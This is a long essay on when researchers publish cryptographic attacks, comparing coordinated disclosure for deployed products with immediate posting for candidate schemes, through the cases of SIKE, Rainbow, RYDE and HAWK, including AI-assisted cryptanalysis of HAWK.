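# When to publish an attack: disclosure norms for deployed and for merely proposed cryptography

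## Two ways to publish an attack

Cryptanalysts look for ways to defeat cryptography, the methods used to keep data secret and prove who sent it. The timing of publication usually depends on whether anyone relies on the method yet. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a complete attack on SIKE to a public preprint server. SIKE was an encryption method then under review for standardization in the United States. Three researchers at ETH Zurich found weaknesses in the messaging app Threema and told the company in October 2022, before publishing in January 2023.

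A candidate scheme, such as SIKE was, is a cryptographic design that its designers have proposed for review or standardization and that does not yet protect real users. A deployed system, such as Threema, is any protocol, product, chip or software library that protects real users now. In immediate open posting, the finders publish the full attack as soon as they have written it up, with no waiting period for anyone. In coordinated disclosure, they first tell the party that can fix the flaw, and publish after a fix or on an agreed date. Until then, those who know of the attack are under an embargo, which means they agree not to publish it. The two kinds of target can overlap when a product, called an early adopter, uses a candidate scheme before it is standardized. An attack on the scheme then also affects the product's users.

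AI safety researchers face a similar choice. A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block, and it affects models people use today. An alignment proposal is a suggested method for making AI systems pursue intended goals. A flaw in the proposal puts no user at risk unless a deployed model relies on that method.

### What an attack breaks and what it costs

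Cryptographers build systems in layers. In *Analysing Cryptography in the Wild*, Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson, who have spent about two decades analysing products that people already use, distinguish schemes, such as modes of encryption, from protocols, such as TLS, which secures web connections. A scheme is a set of algorithms for one job, such as algorithms to generate keys, encrypt and decrypt. A protocol is an exchange of messages between two or more parties that uses schemes. An implementation is the code or chip that carries them out.

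A sound result at one layer guarantees little at the next. SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, had a security proof, but Albrecht, Paterson and a co-author broke the protocol in 2009 using a property that the proof's model had left out. A later theorem in a refined model failed in the same way in 2023, when other researchers published a practical attack. The layer also determines who can fix a flaw. One maintainer can fix a bug in a library, but a protocol flaw may require every vendor that supports the protocol to act, and a broken scheme often can't be patched and has to be replaced.

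The most serious result is key recovery, in which the attacker computes a user's secret key from public information and can then read or sign whatever the owner could. Plaintext recovery reveals messages but leaves the key secret. Cryptographers also consider a scheme broken if an attacker can tell which of two chosen messages a ciphertext contains (resistance to this is "IND-CPA security"). Albrecht and Paterson warn that vendors may dismiss a result of this last kind until somebody recovers a key or a message.

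Analysts measure an attack by the number of computing steps it takes, written as a power of two. The convention comes from guessing keys: a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A processor that performs a billion steps a second would finish an attack of 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, in under five minutes. An attack of 2^60 steps would take it 37 years, or a thousand such processors about two weeks. An attack of 2^108 steps, about 3 × 10^32, would take one processor some 10^16 years, and a million of them around ten billion years. A step in a real attack can be much slower than this, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, or about 2^10. That slowdown matters a good deal for an attack of 2^60 steps but hardly at all for one of 2^108, which is out of reach anyway.

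A cryptanalyst who reduces the work of breaking a scheme from 2^128 steps to 2^108 has found a real weakness, but one that nobody can exploit. If the attack takes only 2^38 steps, anyone with a laptop can recover the keys. Attacks also tend to become easier once people start looking for improvements. Albrecht and Paterson use the case of MEGA, an encrypted cloud storage service, to answer vendors who might dismiss an attack of 2^60 steps as impractical. The first published attack on MEGA could recover a user's private key after the user had logged in 512 times. MEGA replied that, according to its logs, no user had logged in that often. Within a couple of months, other researchers had reduced the number of logins to six, and a few months later another team reduced it to two.

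### Why the practices differ

An attack on a candidate scheme exposes almost nobody, since no one has yet entrusted data to it. The designers may be able to save the scheme by enlarging its parameters or changing its construction. If they cannot, the reviewers drop it. Neither remedy needs secrecy, and if publication is delayed, other analysts spend months on a broken scheme while a standards body keeps weighing it against sound rivals. A company may also begin to build the scheme into a product, which would put the product's users at risk.

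A candidate also earns trust by surviving public attacks. Nobody can prove outright that a practical public-key scheme is secure. The best proofs show that breaking the scheme would mean solving a particular mathematical problem, and the main evidence that the problem is hard is that capable people have tried for years to solve it and failed. If analysts kept their successes private, the absence of known attacks would not be evidence that a candidate is secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore uses a public mailing list, pqc-forum, for discussing and attacking its post-quantum candidates, which are schemes intended to withstand quantum computers.

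A published break can also be useful to designers. In one abstract listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), researchers announce "a full break" of a 2018 candidate for a verifiable delay function, a computation that takes a fixed time to perform but is quick to check. They then loosened the mathematical assumption behind the candidate and built new constructions on the looser version. Attackers have their own reason to publish quickly, because the first to post gets the credit. In its guidelines for authors, the IACR (2014) gives a public priority date as a reason to post to its preprint server, the Cryptology ePrint Archive (ePrint).

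An attack on a deployed system puts its users at risk, and they can seldom fix the flaw without the vendor. An attacker who reads the paper on the day it appears can exploit the flaw until the vendor ships a fix and users install it. Albrecht and Paterson describe the standard procedure as a private report to the vendor with a deadline, typically 90 days, after which the researchers publish whether or not a fix exists. In their experience the deadline may be extended to 120 days but no further, and they strongly recommend that researchers keep full control of the timing.

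Albrecht and Paterson also reject the common belief that researchers owe the vendor something. Researchers and vendors usually have no legal or commercial relationship, and Albrecht and Paterson feel responsible instead to the people who rely on the product, some of whom have no choice. So if an inexperienced team has designed a protocol badly from the start, a public warning may protect its users better than waiting for patches. But many users cannot simply leave, so Albrecht and Paterson still think cooperating with vendors is a solid strategy.

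Using an intermediary can hinder disclosure. Researchers disclosed the 2009 attack on SSH through a British government body, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, then said on their website that they could not assess the attack because the report lacked technical detail and the Centre would not share more. Albrecht and Paterson now advise against using any intermediary, including the firms that run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay for reports and often want the findings kept secret in return.

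### The case for full disclosure

Some researchers have argued for also publishing flaws in deployed systems immediately, a practice known as full disclosure. Koch, Hartung and colleagues describe the trade-off in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*. If a flaw is only reported privately, the vendor can ignore the report and leave the flaw for others to find. Full disclosure forces the vendor to act, but attackers know of the flaw before a fix exists. The compromise is a private report with a deadline for publication, which the security field long called "responsible disclosure".

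The best evidence for putting pressure on vendors comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) recounts that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date, the only arrangement the team calls "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though the term is usually used more broadly. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Meanwhile, attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so secrecy protected users less than it seemed to. After the team imposed deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These results support setting a deadline, but they don't show that a deadline of zero would work better, since vendors need some time to write and test a patch.

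Project Zero goes further and argues that publishing an occasional unfixed flaw helps attackers little in the short term. A typical report covers only one of the several flaws an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument applies poorly to cryptography. Project Zero itself lists design flaws and logic bugs among the disclosures that opportunistic attackers wait for, because they take little further work to exploit. A key recovery attack that needs little computation fits that description well, since the published paper may contain nearly everything an attacker needs.

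A fix also gives information away, because attackers study patches to work out what they repair. Project Zero treats a public source code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure. Koch and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ashish Arora and co-authors, which found that patched vulnerabilities attracted more exploitation than those that were secret or public but unpatched. Albrecht and Paterson have met vendors who enthusiastically began patching in public code repositories before any new version could reach users, which effectively ended the embargo.

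### The written rules

The international standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), is written for vendors. It covers how a company should receive reports of vulnerabilities and publish advisories about them, and it imposes no general deadline. The table of contents of the British edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (BSI, 2020), lists a preferred contact mechanism as the only required element of a vendor's disclosure policy and "Disclosure timeline" as one of the optional elements. The introduction explains that no single fixed process could suit every case. It also defines a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions in a "system, product, component, or service" that violates a security policy, which on a natural reading excludes a candidate scheme that exists only as a specification.

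ISO confirmed the standard in 2024 and has since decided to revise it. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, dates that decision to 26 September 2025. Its entry for the new project widens the audience from vendors to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", which would include researchers.

Project Zero's rules are far more specific, and many people treat its 90 days as the norm:

- The vendor has 90 days from the report. If it ships a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix.
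- If the vendor commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero may wait for it, but publishes by day 120 at the latest.
- If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is 7 days.
- If the vendor declines to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the matter as an ordinary bug.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which, within about a week of a report, it also names the vendor, the product and the date on which the deadline expires, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). Project Zero hopes this will help companies that build on other companies' code to prepare their own updates. The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when its public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, included reports to Apple from 30 October with deadlines of 28 January 2027. Fix times on the list ranged from the same day to 101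 days. Six reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

Most vendors meet the deadline. By 29 July 2025 Project Zero had applied it to 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published 95 (4.5%) before users had a patch. Since the team introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension, and 60 have become public unfixed. Google has made ten exceptions. The longest, at 216 days, was for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, and four others were for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. Albrecht and Paterson consider 90 days unrealistic from the outset for hardware flaws. Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware and software, though half of its exceptions involve chips.

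Academic researchers also face the rules of the conferences where they hope to publish. In 2026, Koch and colleagues read the calls for papers of ten leading security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026, then checked what authors had done in practice. To choose papers for this check, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords, kept all 19 matching privacy papers, and drew 23 security papers at random from groups sorted by year and by the conference's disclosure policy.

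Most of the calls for papers contained no specific disclosure requirement. The NDSS organisers tell authors who report a potentially high-impact vulnerability to discuss their plan for responsible disclosure, and IEEE S&P has had a separate section on vulnerability disclosure since 2021. The ESORICS calls from 2019 onwards do not mention disclosure. Yet in 16 of the 23 security papers, the authors reported telling every responsible party. In one they reported telling some, and in six they mentioned no disclosure. Two of those six had an explanation, as the flaws in one were already patched and the anonymity of a blockchain left nobody to contact in the other. Among the 19 privacy papers, the authors reported telling every responsible party in four and some in three, and mentioned no disclosure in twelve.

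The security field's habit is thus firmer than its written rules. But the sample is small, includes no IACR conference, and depends on what authors chose to mention. The search terms for security papers, "vulnerability" and variants of "detect", also favour papers on bug-finding tools over cryptanalysis. The reasoning still applies to cryptography. Koch and colleagues justify a duty to disclose security flaws by assuming that someone will abuse any flaw left open, and they doubt that the duty extends to breaches of privacy law, which may harm nobody. Nobody can be harmed through a flaw in a candidate scheme without users, so this reasoning creates no duty to disclose it.

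Recent calls for papers put more weight on ethics in general. USENIX rejects without review any paper submitted to its 2026 security conference that lacks a discussion of research ethics, and SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for ACM CCS 2026 has a similar requirement for papers with potential ethical concerns. Two applied cryptography conferences have borrowed from the practice of security conferences. ACNS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 has a section on vulnerability disclosure adapted from IEEE S&P. SPACE, in its *Call for Papers* for the same year, asks authors to clarify ethical and legal concerns about highly critical vulnerabilities but lets them post on ePrint.

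The IACR itself gives little guidance on disclosure. ToSC's *Publication Ethics*, TCHES's *Publication Ethics* and Communications in Cryptology's *Policy on publication ethics*, which cover three of its journals, contain the same sentence: "When applicable, we expect authors to follow a responsible disclosure process." None of the three specifies when this applies, whom to tell or how long to wait. The 2026 call for papers of CHES, the IACR's conference on cryptographic hardware, invites attacks on implementations but has no instruction about warning vendors. The 2014 guidelines encourage authors to put all submissions on ePrint "as soon as practically possible" and make no exception for attacks on products. Authors who have broken a product must decide for themselves how to reconcile that advice with the journals' call for responsible disclosure.

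We found no written rule on attacks on deployed systems for the IACR's *Cryptology ePrint Archive*, though its separate acceptance and publishing conditions may contain one. According to the archive, its editors make a minimal check that a paper really deals with cryptology and do not referee it for quality or correctness. The IACR may have written little on the subject partly because its flagship conferences see few such papers. Albrecht and Paterson report that attacks on deployed products regularly win awards at security conferences but rarely appear at the IACR's main venues, where many reviewers think they lack scientific significance.

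## SIKE and Rainbow: candidates broken in public

Researchers who break a candidate scheme get clearer instructions. In 2016, NIST announced a search for post-quantum signature schemes and key encapsulation mechanisms (KEMs), which let two parties agree on a secret key. NIST's *Evaluation Criteria* (2017) "strongly encourages public evaluation and publication of the results". It also promises that NIST will publish all of its own analysis and consider outside comments when choosing algorithms.

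### How NIST collects attacks

Designers had until 30 November 2017 to submit. NIST's *Round 1 Submissions* lists 69 candidates, five of them marked as withdrawn, and gives each a link for sending an "official comment". NIST posts every relevant comment in full and forwards those from pqc-forum subscribers to the whole list, so a scheme's designers learn of an attack at the same time as their rivals, NIST and anyone else who subscribes.

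The attacks began within weeks. On 2 January 2018, Ron Steinfeld and Fernando Virdia submitted separate attacks on the candidate CFPKM 15 minutes apart. In the thread *OFFICIAL COMMENT: CFPKM* (2018), Jacob Alperin-Sheriff of NIST asked whether they had coordinated, and Steinfeld replied that it was a coincidence. Virdia's message had not appeared on the forum, so Alperin-Sheriff posted it there. If either had given the designers a few weeks' notice, the other would have published first.

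NIST's staff were also looking for attacks, but they were less sure when to publish them. In an internal exchange on 21 December 2017, they discussed posting their own attacks on candidates, and one of them was tempted to hold off. NIST had promised to publish its analysis but had set no date. Publishing an attack in the first weeks might make NIST seem to have already made up its mind about a candidate, but waiting would waste outside analysts' time.

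### The break of SIKE

SIKE is a KEM built on SIDH, a key exchange that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. SIKE was slower than many of its rivals but more compact than any of them. On 5 July 2022, NIST announced the first algorithms it would standardize and advanced SIKE and three other candidates to a fourth round of review.

The best general attacks known at the time were too slow to be practical. According to *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), these attacks took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of *p*, the large prime that sets the size of the system. SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, uses a 434-bit prime, so an attack would take about 2^108 steps. The designers were confident enough to invite attacks, and in 2021 Craig Costello, one of the SIKE team, announced prizes totalling 55,000 US dollars for breaking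 two miniature versions. He also urged the designers of other schemes to set similar challenges.

On Saturday 30 July 2022, Castryck and Decru, at KU Leuven, posted their paper to ePrint together with working code. Their program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about an hour on a single processor core. The same day, a third party, Doge Protocol (2022), posted a link to the paper and its list of running times on pqc-forum, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao replied 14 minutes later, calling the result legitimate and very impressive and congratulating Castryck and Decru. Jao had already seen the paper but had kept quiet so that they could announce it themselves.

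In SIDH, two people, Alice and Bob, start from the same public elliptic curve and each take a secret walk to another curve. Each step is an isogeny, a map between curves that preserves the arithmetic of the points on them. Alice and Bob publish the curves they reach. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's curve. Both arrive at the same place and derive a key from it. Nobody knows an efficient way to reconstruct such a walk from its two ends. But the second pair of walks meet only if Alice and Bob also publish where their secret maps send certain agreed points. Researchers had long distrusted this extra information. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, by Maino, Martindale and colleagues, recounts a series of papers from 2017 onwards that used it to weaken variants of SIDH, though none affected SIKE's own parameters.

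Castryck and Decru used the extra points to test guesses. Bob's secret is a number written in base 3, and each digit decides which of three directions he takes at one step. The attacker guesses a digit, then combines two elliptic curves, one of them specially constructed, into a two-dimensional object called an abelian surface. Bob's published points determine a walk from this surface to others. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, explains why the end of that walk reveals whether the guess was right. About *p*^3/2880 of the surfaces cannot be split back into two elliptic curves and only about *p*^2/288 can, so a wrong guess should produce a split with probability around 10/*p*, which is practically zero. After a correct guess, a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 guarantees a split. The attacker keeps the guess that produces one and moves on to the next digit.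 The attacker has to guess the first few digits together, but each later digit needs at most two tests, because if two directions fail the third must be right.

Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* relates that Decru had been trying to extend SIDH and, when that failed, wondered whether the same approach could break it. He and Castryck searched the literature and came across Kani's theorem, which had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH. By Castryck's account, the attack then took them a day or two.

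Other researchers could check the result almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland prepared a live demonstration for 1 August, two days after the paper appeared. The original code ran only in Magma, an expensive closed-source program that many cryptographers cannot get. So Giacomo Pope of the security firm NCC Group, with help from others, produced a working version for SageMath, which is free, in about 24 hours. Pope (2022) reports in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, posted on 8 August, that mathematical shortcuts and better programming had also made the attack much faster.

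| Version of SIKE | NIST security level | Castryck and Decru's code | Pope's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182-bit prize challenge | none | 4 minutes | not given |
| 217-bit prize challenge | none | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes | 1 to 2 hours |

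Larger keys could not rescue the scheme, because the attack's running time grows so slowly with key size. Jao's first message mentioned another possible repair, which was to generate a random starting curve whose endomorphism ring (the collection of maps from the curve to itself) nobody knew. The attack seemed to depend on knowing this ring, but Jao warned in the same message that attacks only ever get better and that the dependence might turn out to be an illusion.

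Within eleven days, two more papers had attacked SIDH with arbitrary starting curves. *An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022), posted on 8 August, needed no special knowledge of the curve. Its method was slower than Castryck and Decru's but still significantly reduced the security of SIDH. On 10 August, *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (Robert, 2022) showed that even a random starting curve gave no real protection. Christopher Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, brought news of such a break to pqc-forum that evening. If Castryck and Decru had given the designers 90 days in private, the SIKE team might have spent much of that time on a repair that other specialists ruled out in less than two weeks.

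An embargo might not have lasted 90 days anyway. Maino and colleagues describe the Bristol attack as mostly rather than fully independent because Luciano Maino had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. Still, two groups reached much the same attack at nearly the same time, after eleven years in which nobody had found one. Others might have been close too, including some who did not intend to publish.

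Earlier that year, SIKE had faced a milder problem called Hertzbleed. This was a side-channel attack, which exploits how a computer behaves while it runs a scheme. The attacker sent malformed public keys and learned about the secret key from small changes in the processor's speed. A member of the SIKE team explained in the pqc-forum thread *HertzBleed* that checking for malformed keys would stop the attack with a 5% to 6% slowdown, and that Microsoft's SIDH library already included the check. A vendor with advance notice could patch this implementation flaw, whereas Castryck and Decru had broken the scheme itself.

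NIST took the news calmly. Dustin Moody, who helps lead the standardization effort, told Inside Quantum Technology in August that SIKE was unlikely to survive the fourth round and that the evaluation process was working. Some pqc-forum subscribers asked for a new call for KEMs, since SIKE had been the only candidate in the round built on very different mathematics. Moody replied on 11 August that NIST had no such plans for the time being, because the remaining candidates could provide the alternative it wanted. NIST selected one of them, HQC, in March 2025. Jao told Quanta Magazine that the break was a surprise and a disappointment, but added that "at least it got broken now". NIST now notes beside SIKE's fourth-round entry that the SIKE team itself considers SIKE and SIDH insecure.

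### Rainbow and the argument over warnings

SIKE was the second prominent candidate broken that year. The first was Rainbow, a signature scheme and a finalist in NIST's selection process. Ward Beullens of IBM broke it in February 2022, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*. Experts had believed that breaking Rainbow at its lowest security level would take at least 2^128 operations. IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* reports that the team recovered the secret key in 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. The Rainbow designers ran the attack themselves and confirmed that it worked.

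Unlike SIKE, Rainbow could have survived with larger parameters. Its designers proposed using their level 3 parameters for level 1 and their level 5 parameters for level 3. IBM Research objects that a repaired Rainbow would be slower and have much larger keys, making it less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the simpler and better-understood scheme it is based on. NIST left Rainbow out when it announced its choices on 5 July.

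If Beullens had kept the attack private for 120 days, the longest wait Albrecht and Paterson usually allow a vendor, it would have become public in June, leaving other cryptographers at most five weeks to examine it before NIST announced its decision. Beullens could have told NIST in confidence, but the agency would then have had to drop a finalist without explaining why, in a process it had promised to run in the open.

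Subscribers to pqc-forum also argued over how far NIST should go in warning people about weakened schemes. Everyone agreed that it had to warn them about Rainbow at level 1, where the attack had been run. They disagreed about attacks that nobody could carry out. The new method would need about 2^131 operations to break Rainbow at level 3 and 2^164 at level 5, down from the designers' 2017 estimates of 2^217.4 and 2^275.4. Both new figures are far beyond any computer, but one participant argued that NIST should issue a warning about the drop. A scheme whose estimated security falls by a factor of 2^86 or 2^111 in five years may well weaken further.

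The same participant wanted NIST to apply that rule to lattice schemes, including Kyber, which would soon become NIST's main choice for encryption. In 2010 researchers had proposed lattices of dimension 256 to match AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. By 2022 attacks had improved, and designers were using dimensions of 512 or 640 instead. Kyber's designers had conceded that an attack on their smallest version, Kyber-512, might need only 2^135.5 elementary operations, below the 2^143 that NIST required for its lowest security level. NIST had said it would discard a parameter set that missed that level but might only relabel one that missed a higher level.

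Peikert, on the other side, saw an obvious difference between Rainbow and the remaining lattice candidates. A demonstration had shown that Rainbow's parameters fell far short of their targets, while in Peikert's view the known attacks on the lattice candidates came nowhere near doing the same. The low estimates for lattice attacks also ignored the enormous memory they need. The reply was that NIST should make the same allowance for memory when judging every candidate.

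If NIST waits for a demonstration, its warning will arrive when anyone with a laptop can already run the attack. If it issues a warning after every theoretical advance, it will issue one for almost every seriously studied scheme, and readers will struggle to pick out the dangerous cases. Publishing current and past security estimates would let readers see a decline before it became an emergency. Cryptographers can use such figures, but a company that has put the scheme into a product may need someone to tell it plainly to stop using it.

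### Products that had not waited

Both broken candidates had early adopters. The cryptocurrency ABCMint used its own variant of Rainbow for signatures. On 23 March 2022, a volunteer committee announced on pqc-forum that the currency's parameters were similar to those Beullens had broken (abcmint pqc, 2022, *An ABCMint PQC Upgrade Plan ( ABCMint Version 2 )*). Signatures authorize payments in a cryptocurrency, so anyone who computes an owner's secret key can spend that owner's money.

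The committee planned to move to the larger parameters that Rainbow's designers had proposed. It had no money or programmers yet, but said it would soon start raising funds and recruiting. On 10 June it was inviting people to join a new discussion group. Less than a month later NIST passed over Rainbow altogether, which made the planned upgrade look like a poor investment.

If Beullens had warned ABCMint in February and allowed the usual 90 days, the period would have ended in May, before the committee had opened its discussion group. The warning might have brought the work forward a little, but a project that first has to find programmers is unlikely to replace its signature scheme in three months. The currency's holders might have gained more from hearing at once that their keys were weak, since they could then have decided whether to sell, but the publicity would also have alerted thieves.

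The other early adopter, a private messaging app called xx messenger, was much better prepared. It used SIDH to protect its key exchange against future quantum computers. Its developers responded on the day of the attack, in xx network's *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx* (2022). They congratulated Castryck and Decru and thanked them for publishing, but wished the two "had not posted this attack on a Saturday morning". They told users their messages were still safe because the app had never relied on SIDH alone.

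xx messenger had combined SIDH with a conventional 3072-bit Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which cryptographers call a hybrid design. The two devices mix the secrets from both exchanges into one key, so an attacker who can break only one exchange still lacks a secret needed to compute the key. When SIDH failed, users lost their protection against quantum computers but kept the protection an ordinary app would have given them. Designers can do the same with signatures by requiring two valid ones from different schemes. ABCMint's announcement mentions no second scheme alongside Rainbow.

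A hybrid requires some extra computing and data, and it doesn't remove every harm. Someone may have recorded encrypted messages from the app before July 2022 to read later. Those messages now depend on the conventional exchange alone, which a large enough quantum computer would break. Advance notice could at best have reduced the number of messages sent between the discovery and the switch to a new scheme, and could not have protected those already sent.

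That switch was also difficult. xx network first leaned towards CSIDH, another isogeny-based scheme, which does not publish the extra points that the attack on SIDH exploited. A reader of its forum objected that researchers had cast doubt on CSIDH's resistance to quantum computers, and asked why the app would not adopt Kyber instead. The developers replied that Kyber's keys, at about a kilobyte, would not fit into a single packet on their network, and that a second packet could delay a message by several seconds. They agreed that CSIDH's parameters needed more study and said they needed time to review the research and design a solution. They later chose CTIDH, a version of CSIDH. A few weeks' warning would have let them start this work sooner, but they could hardly have finished it before the attack was published.

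The complaint about publishing on a Saturday is easier to address. An attack that takes an hour on one processor core gives defenders very little time, and many of them are away at the weekend. Waiting until Monday would have delayed Castryck and Decru by two days, and they would have lost credit only if a rival had published in that time. Such a delay is a much smaller step than coordinated disclosure, and the finders don't need to know who uses the scheme.

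A private warning does require them to know that. NIST lists the designers of each candidate but not the products that use it, and anybody can build a candidate into software without telling its designers. Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* names Amazon, Texas Instruments and Microsoft's own research arm among the collaborators on SIKE. Amazon would have been an obvious company to ask, although its part in the design doesn't establish that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, offered SIKE to customers. To warn every adopter, finders would have had to make many such enquiries, and each one would have been a hint that something was wrong with SIKE.

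The responsibility therefore lies mostly with the adopters. They choose a scheme while NIST is still inviting people to break it, and they can expect any successful attack to be published without warning. In August 2022, Moody advised organizations not to go too far yet in adopting post-quantum cryptography, including the algorithms NIST had just selected. A company that wants to start early can use a hybrid and plan how it would replace the new component. If it relies on the candidate alone, its customers face the same risk as users of any other deployed system, but the company won't get the warning that a vendor normally receives.

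### When the attack is wrong

Fast publication also lets mistakes through. On 25 May 2018 Alperin-Sheriff, the NIST employee who had forwarded Virdia's attack, posted a criticism of a candidate called Round2. Twelve days later, in *OFFICIAL COMMENT: Round2*, Alperin-Sheriff (2018) called the criticism a mistake. Alperin-Sheriff had misread the Round2 documents and criticized the scheme for failing to withstand attackers who send ciphertexts of their own and watch how the recipient reacts. This version of Round2 did not have that goal, though almost every other KEM in the competition did.

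A more serious case arose in 2025 over RYDE, a candidate in NIST's later search for additional signature schemes. An attacker can try to forge RYDE signatures by solving the rank syndrome decoding problem, which means finding a hidden low-rank error vector from a set of linear equations. Existing attacks guess part of the vector until there are enough equations to solve for the rest. On 19 July, Sauerbier Couvée (2025) announced a better way to guess, developed with Antonia Wachter-Zeh and Violetta Weger, in *New hybrid attack on RYDE round 2*. The older method guesses *a* zeros in the error vector and multiplies the work by *q*^(*ar*), where *q* is the number of elements in the underlying finite field and *r* is the rank. The new method guesses a random subspace instead, which reduces that factor to roughly its square root.

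Sauerbier Couvée and his colleagues calculated that an attacker could break the three versions of RYDE in 2^104, 2^153 and 2^210 steps. All three versions would have fallen short of their NIST security levels, which are meant to be about as hard to break as AES with 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys. The researchers put their paper on ePrint and said they had informed the RYDE team.

On 4 August, after discussions with that team, they withdrew the claim. Their estimate had relied on an assumption about how many of the remaining equations were independent. Correcting it meant that the attack would succeed only with some further probability, which they had not yet calculated, so they could not support the attack complexities they had announced. They told the forum that RYDE's parameters were still secure.

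Nobody could have caught this error by running the attack, because a computation of 2^104 steps is out of reach. By contrast, Castryck and Decru published a program that produced secret keys within the hour, so anyone with a computer and a copy of Magma could check their attack. When an attack is too large to run, readers have to judge it by its reasoning, including any assumptions the analysts have tested only on small examples. The designers are often best able to check that reasoning. If the three had first shown a draft to RYDE's designers, the designers might have found the mistake before anyone else read the paper. The researchers who found an attack on HAWK, another signature candidate, did show its designers a draft first. RYDE spent 16 days under suspicion, but no users had to change anything in that time because it was only a candidate.

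## HAWK: a candidate's designers warned in private

The designers of HAWK learned of the attack that ended its candidacy several weeks before the public did. Researchers at Anthropic found the attack with the company's AI model, Claude, and sent it to the HAWK team in June 2026. They published it on 28 July, and the team withdrew HAWK the next day. HAWK was not in use, so the private notice couldn't protect any users. The notice let the designers check the attack, but meanwhile other cryptographers kept working on a scheme that a few people already knew was weaker than it seemed.

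### Eleven weeks in the third round

Léo Ducas and three colleagues introduced HAWK in 2022. Its signatures are short, at 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic. Many cryptographers saw it as a successor to Falcon, a similar scheme that NIST was already standardizing. On 14 May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its search for additional signature schemes (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that advanced, and NIST asked for more analysis of the fairly new mathematical problem its security depends on.

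Cryptographers already had an idea where HAWK might be weak. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) had shown that an attacker who knew of an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits. Van Gent and Pulles knew of no such symmetry, so HAWK was safe for the time being. Ludo Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, and he and Daniël van Gent posted the partial attack on ePrint, where anyone could try to complete it.

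Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that several copies of a model called Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack together, using mathematical software and a collection of published papers. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing.

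Anthropic shared the result with the HAWK team in June but does not give the day. It also gave advance copies to "US government and industry partners". It does not name the partners, so it isn't clear whether NIST, a government agency, was among them.

Meanwhile, on 25 June, four researchers outside this circle, Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn, posted a paper on ePrint proposing that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time. That would have been far worse than halving the security, because larger keys would have helped little. The argument depended on four unproven assumptions. The researchers had not tested them and said plainly that they did not claim to have broken HAWK.

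Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University tested the attack by building it. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes 48 hours of work and perhaps a few hundred prompts to Claude and GPT models. The attack makes random attempts until one succeeds, so its speed depends on the success rate. In a toy version of HAWK with dimension parameter *n* = 8, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded. At *n* = 16 none of 51 did, though even at the *n* = 8 success rate, 51 attempts would usually all fail. Better evidence came from the class number, a quantity that governs the odds of success. It grew about 360-fold when *n* doubled, and Saarinen estimated that for real key sizes the number of attempts needed would grow faster than exponentially.

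After discussions with Saarinen and another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, the four had accepted by 30 June that their fourth assumption was not enough to support the conclusion. Saarinen published the full analysis on 5 July.

Meanwhile, Hengyi Luo was developing a third attack. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with little human guidance, to find a different and weaker way of reducing the dimension of HAWK's underlying problem. The anonymous draft is dated 17 July. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Luo identified himself as its author and credited the model only in the pqc-forum thread that followed Anthropic's announcement.

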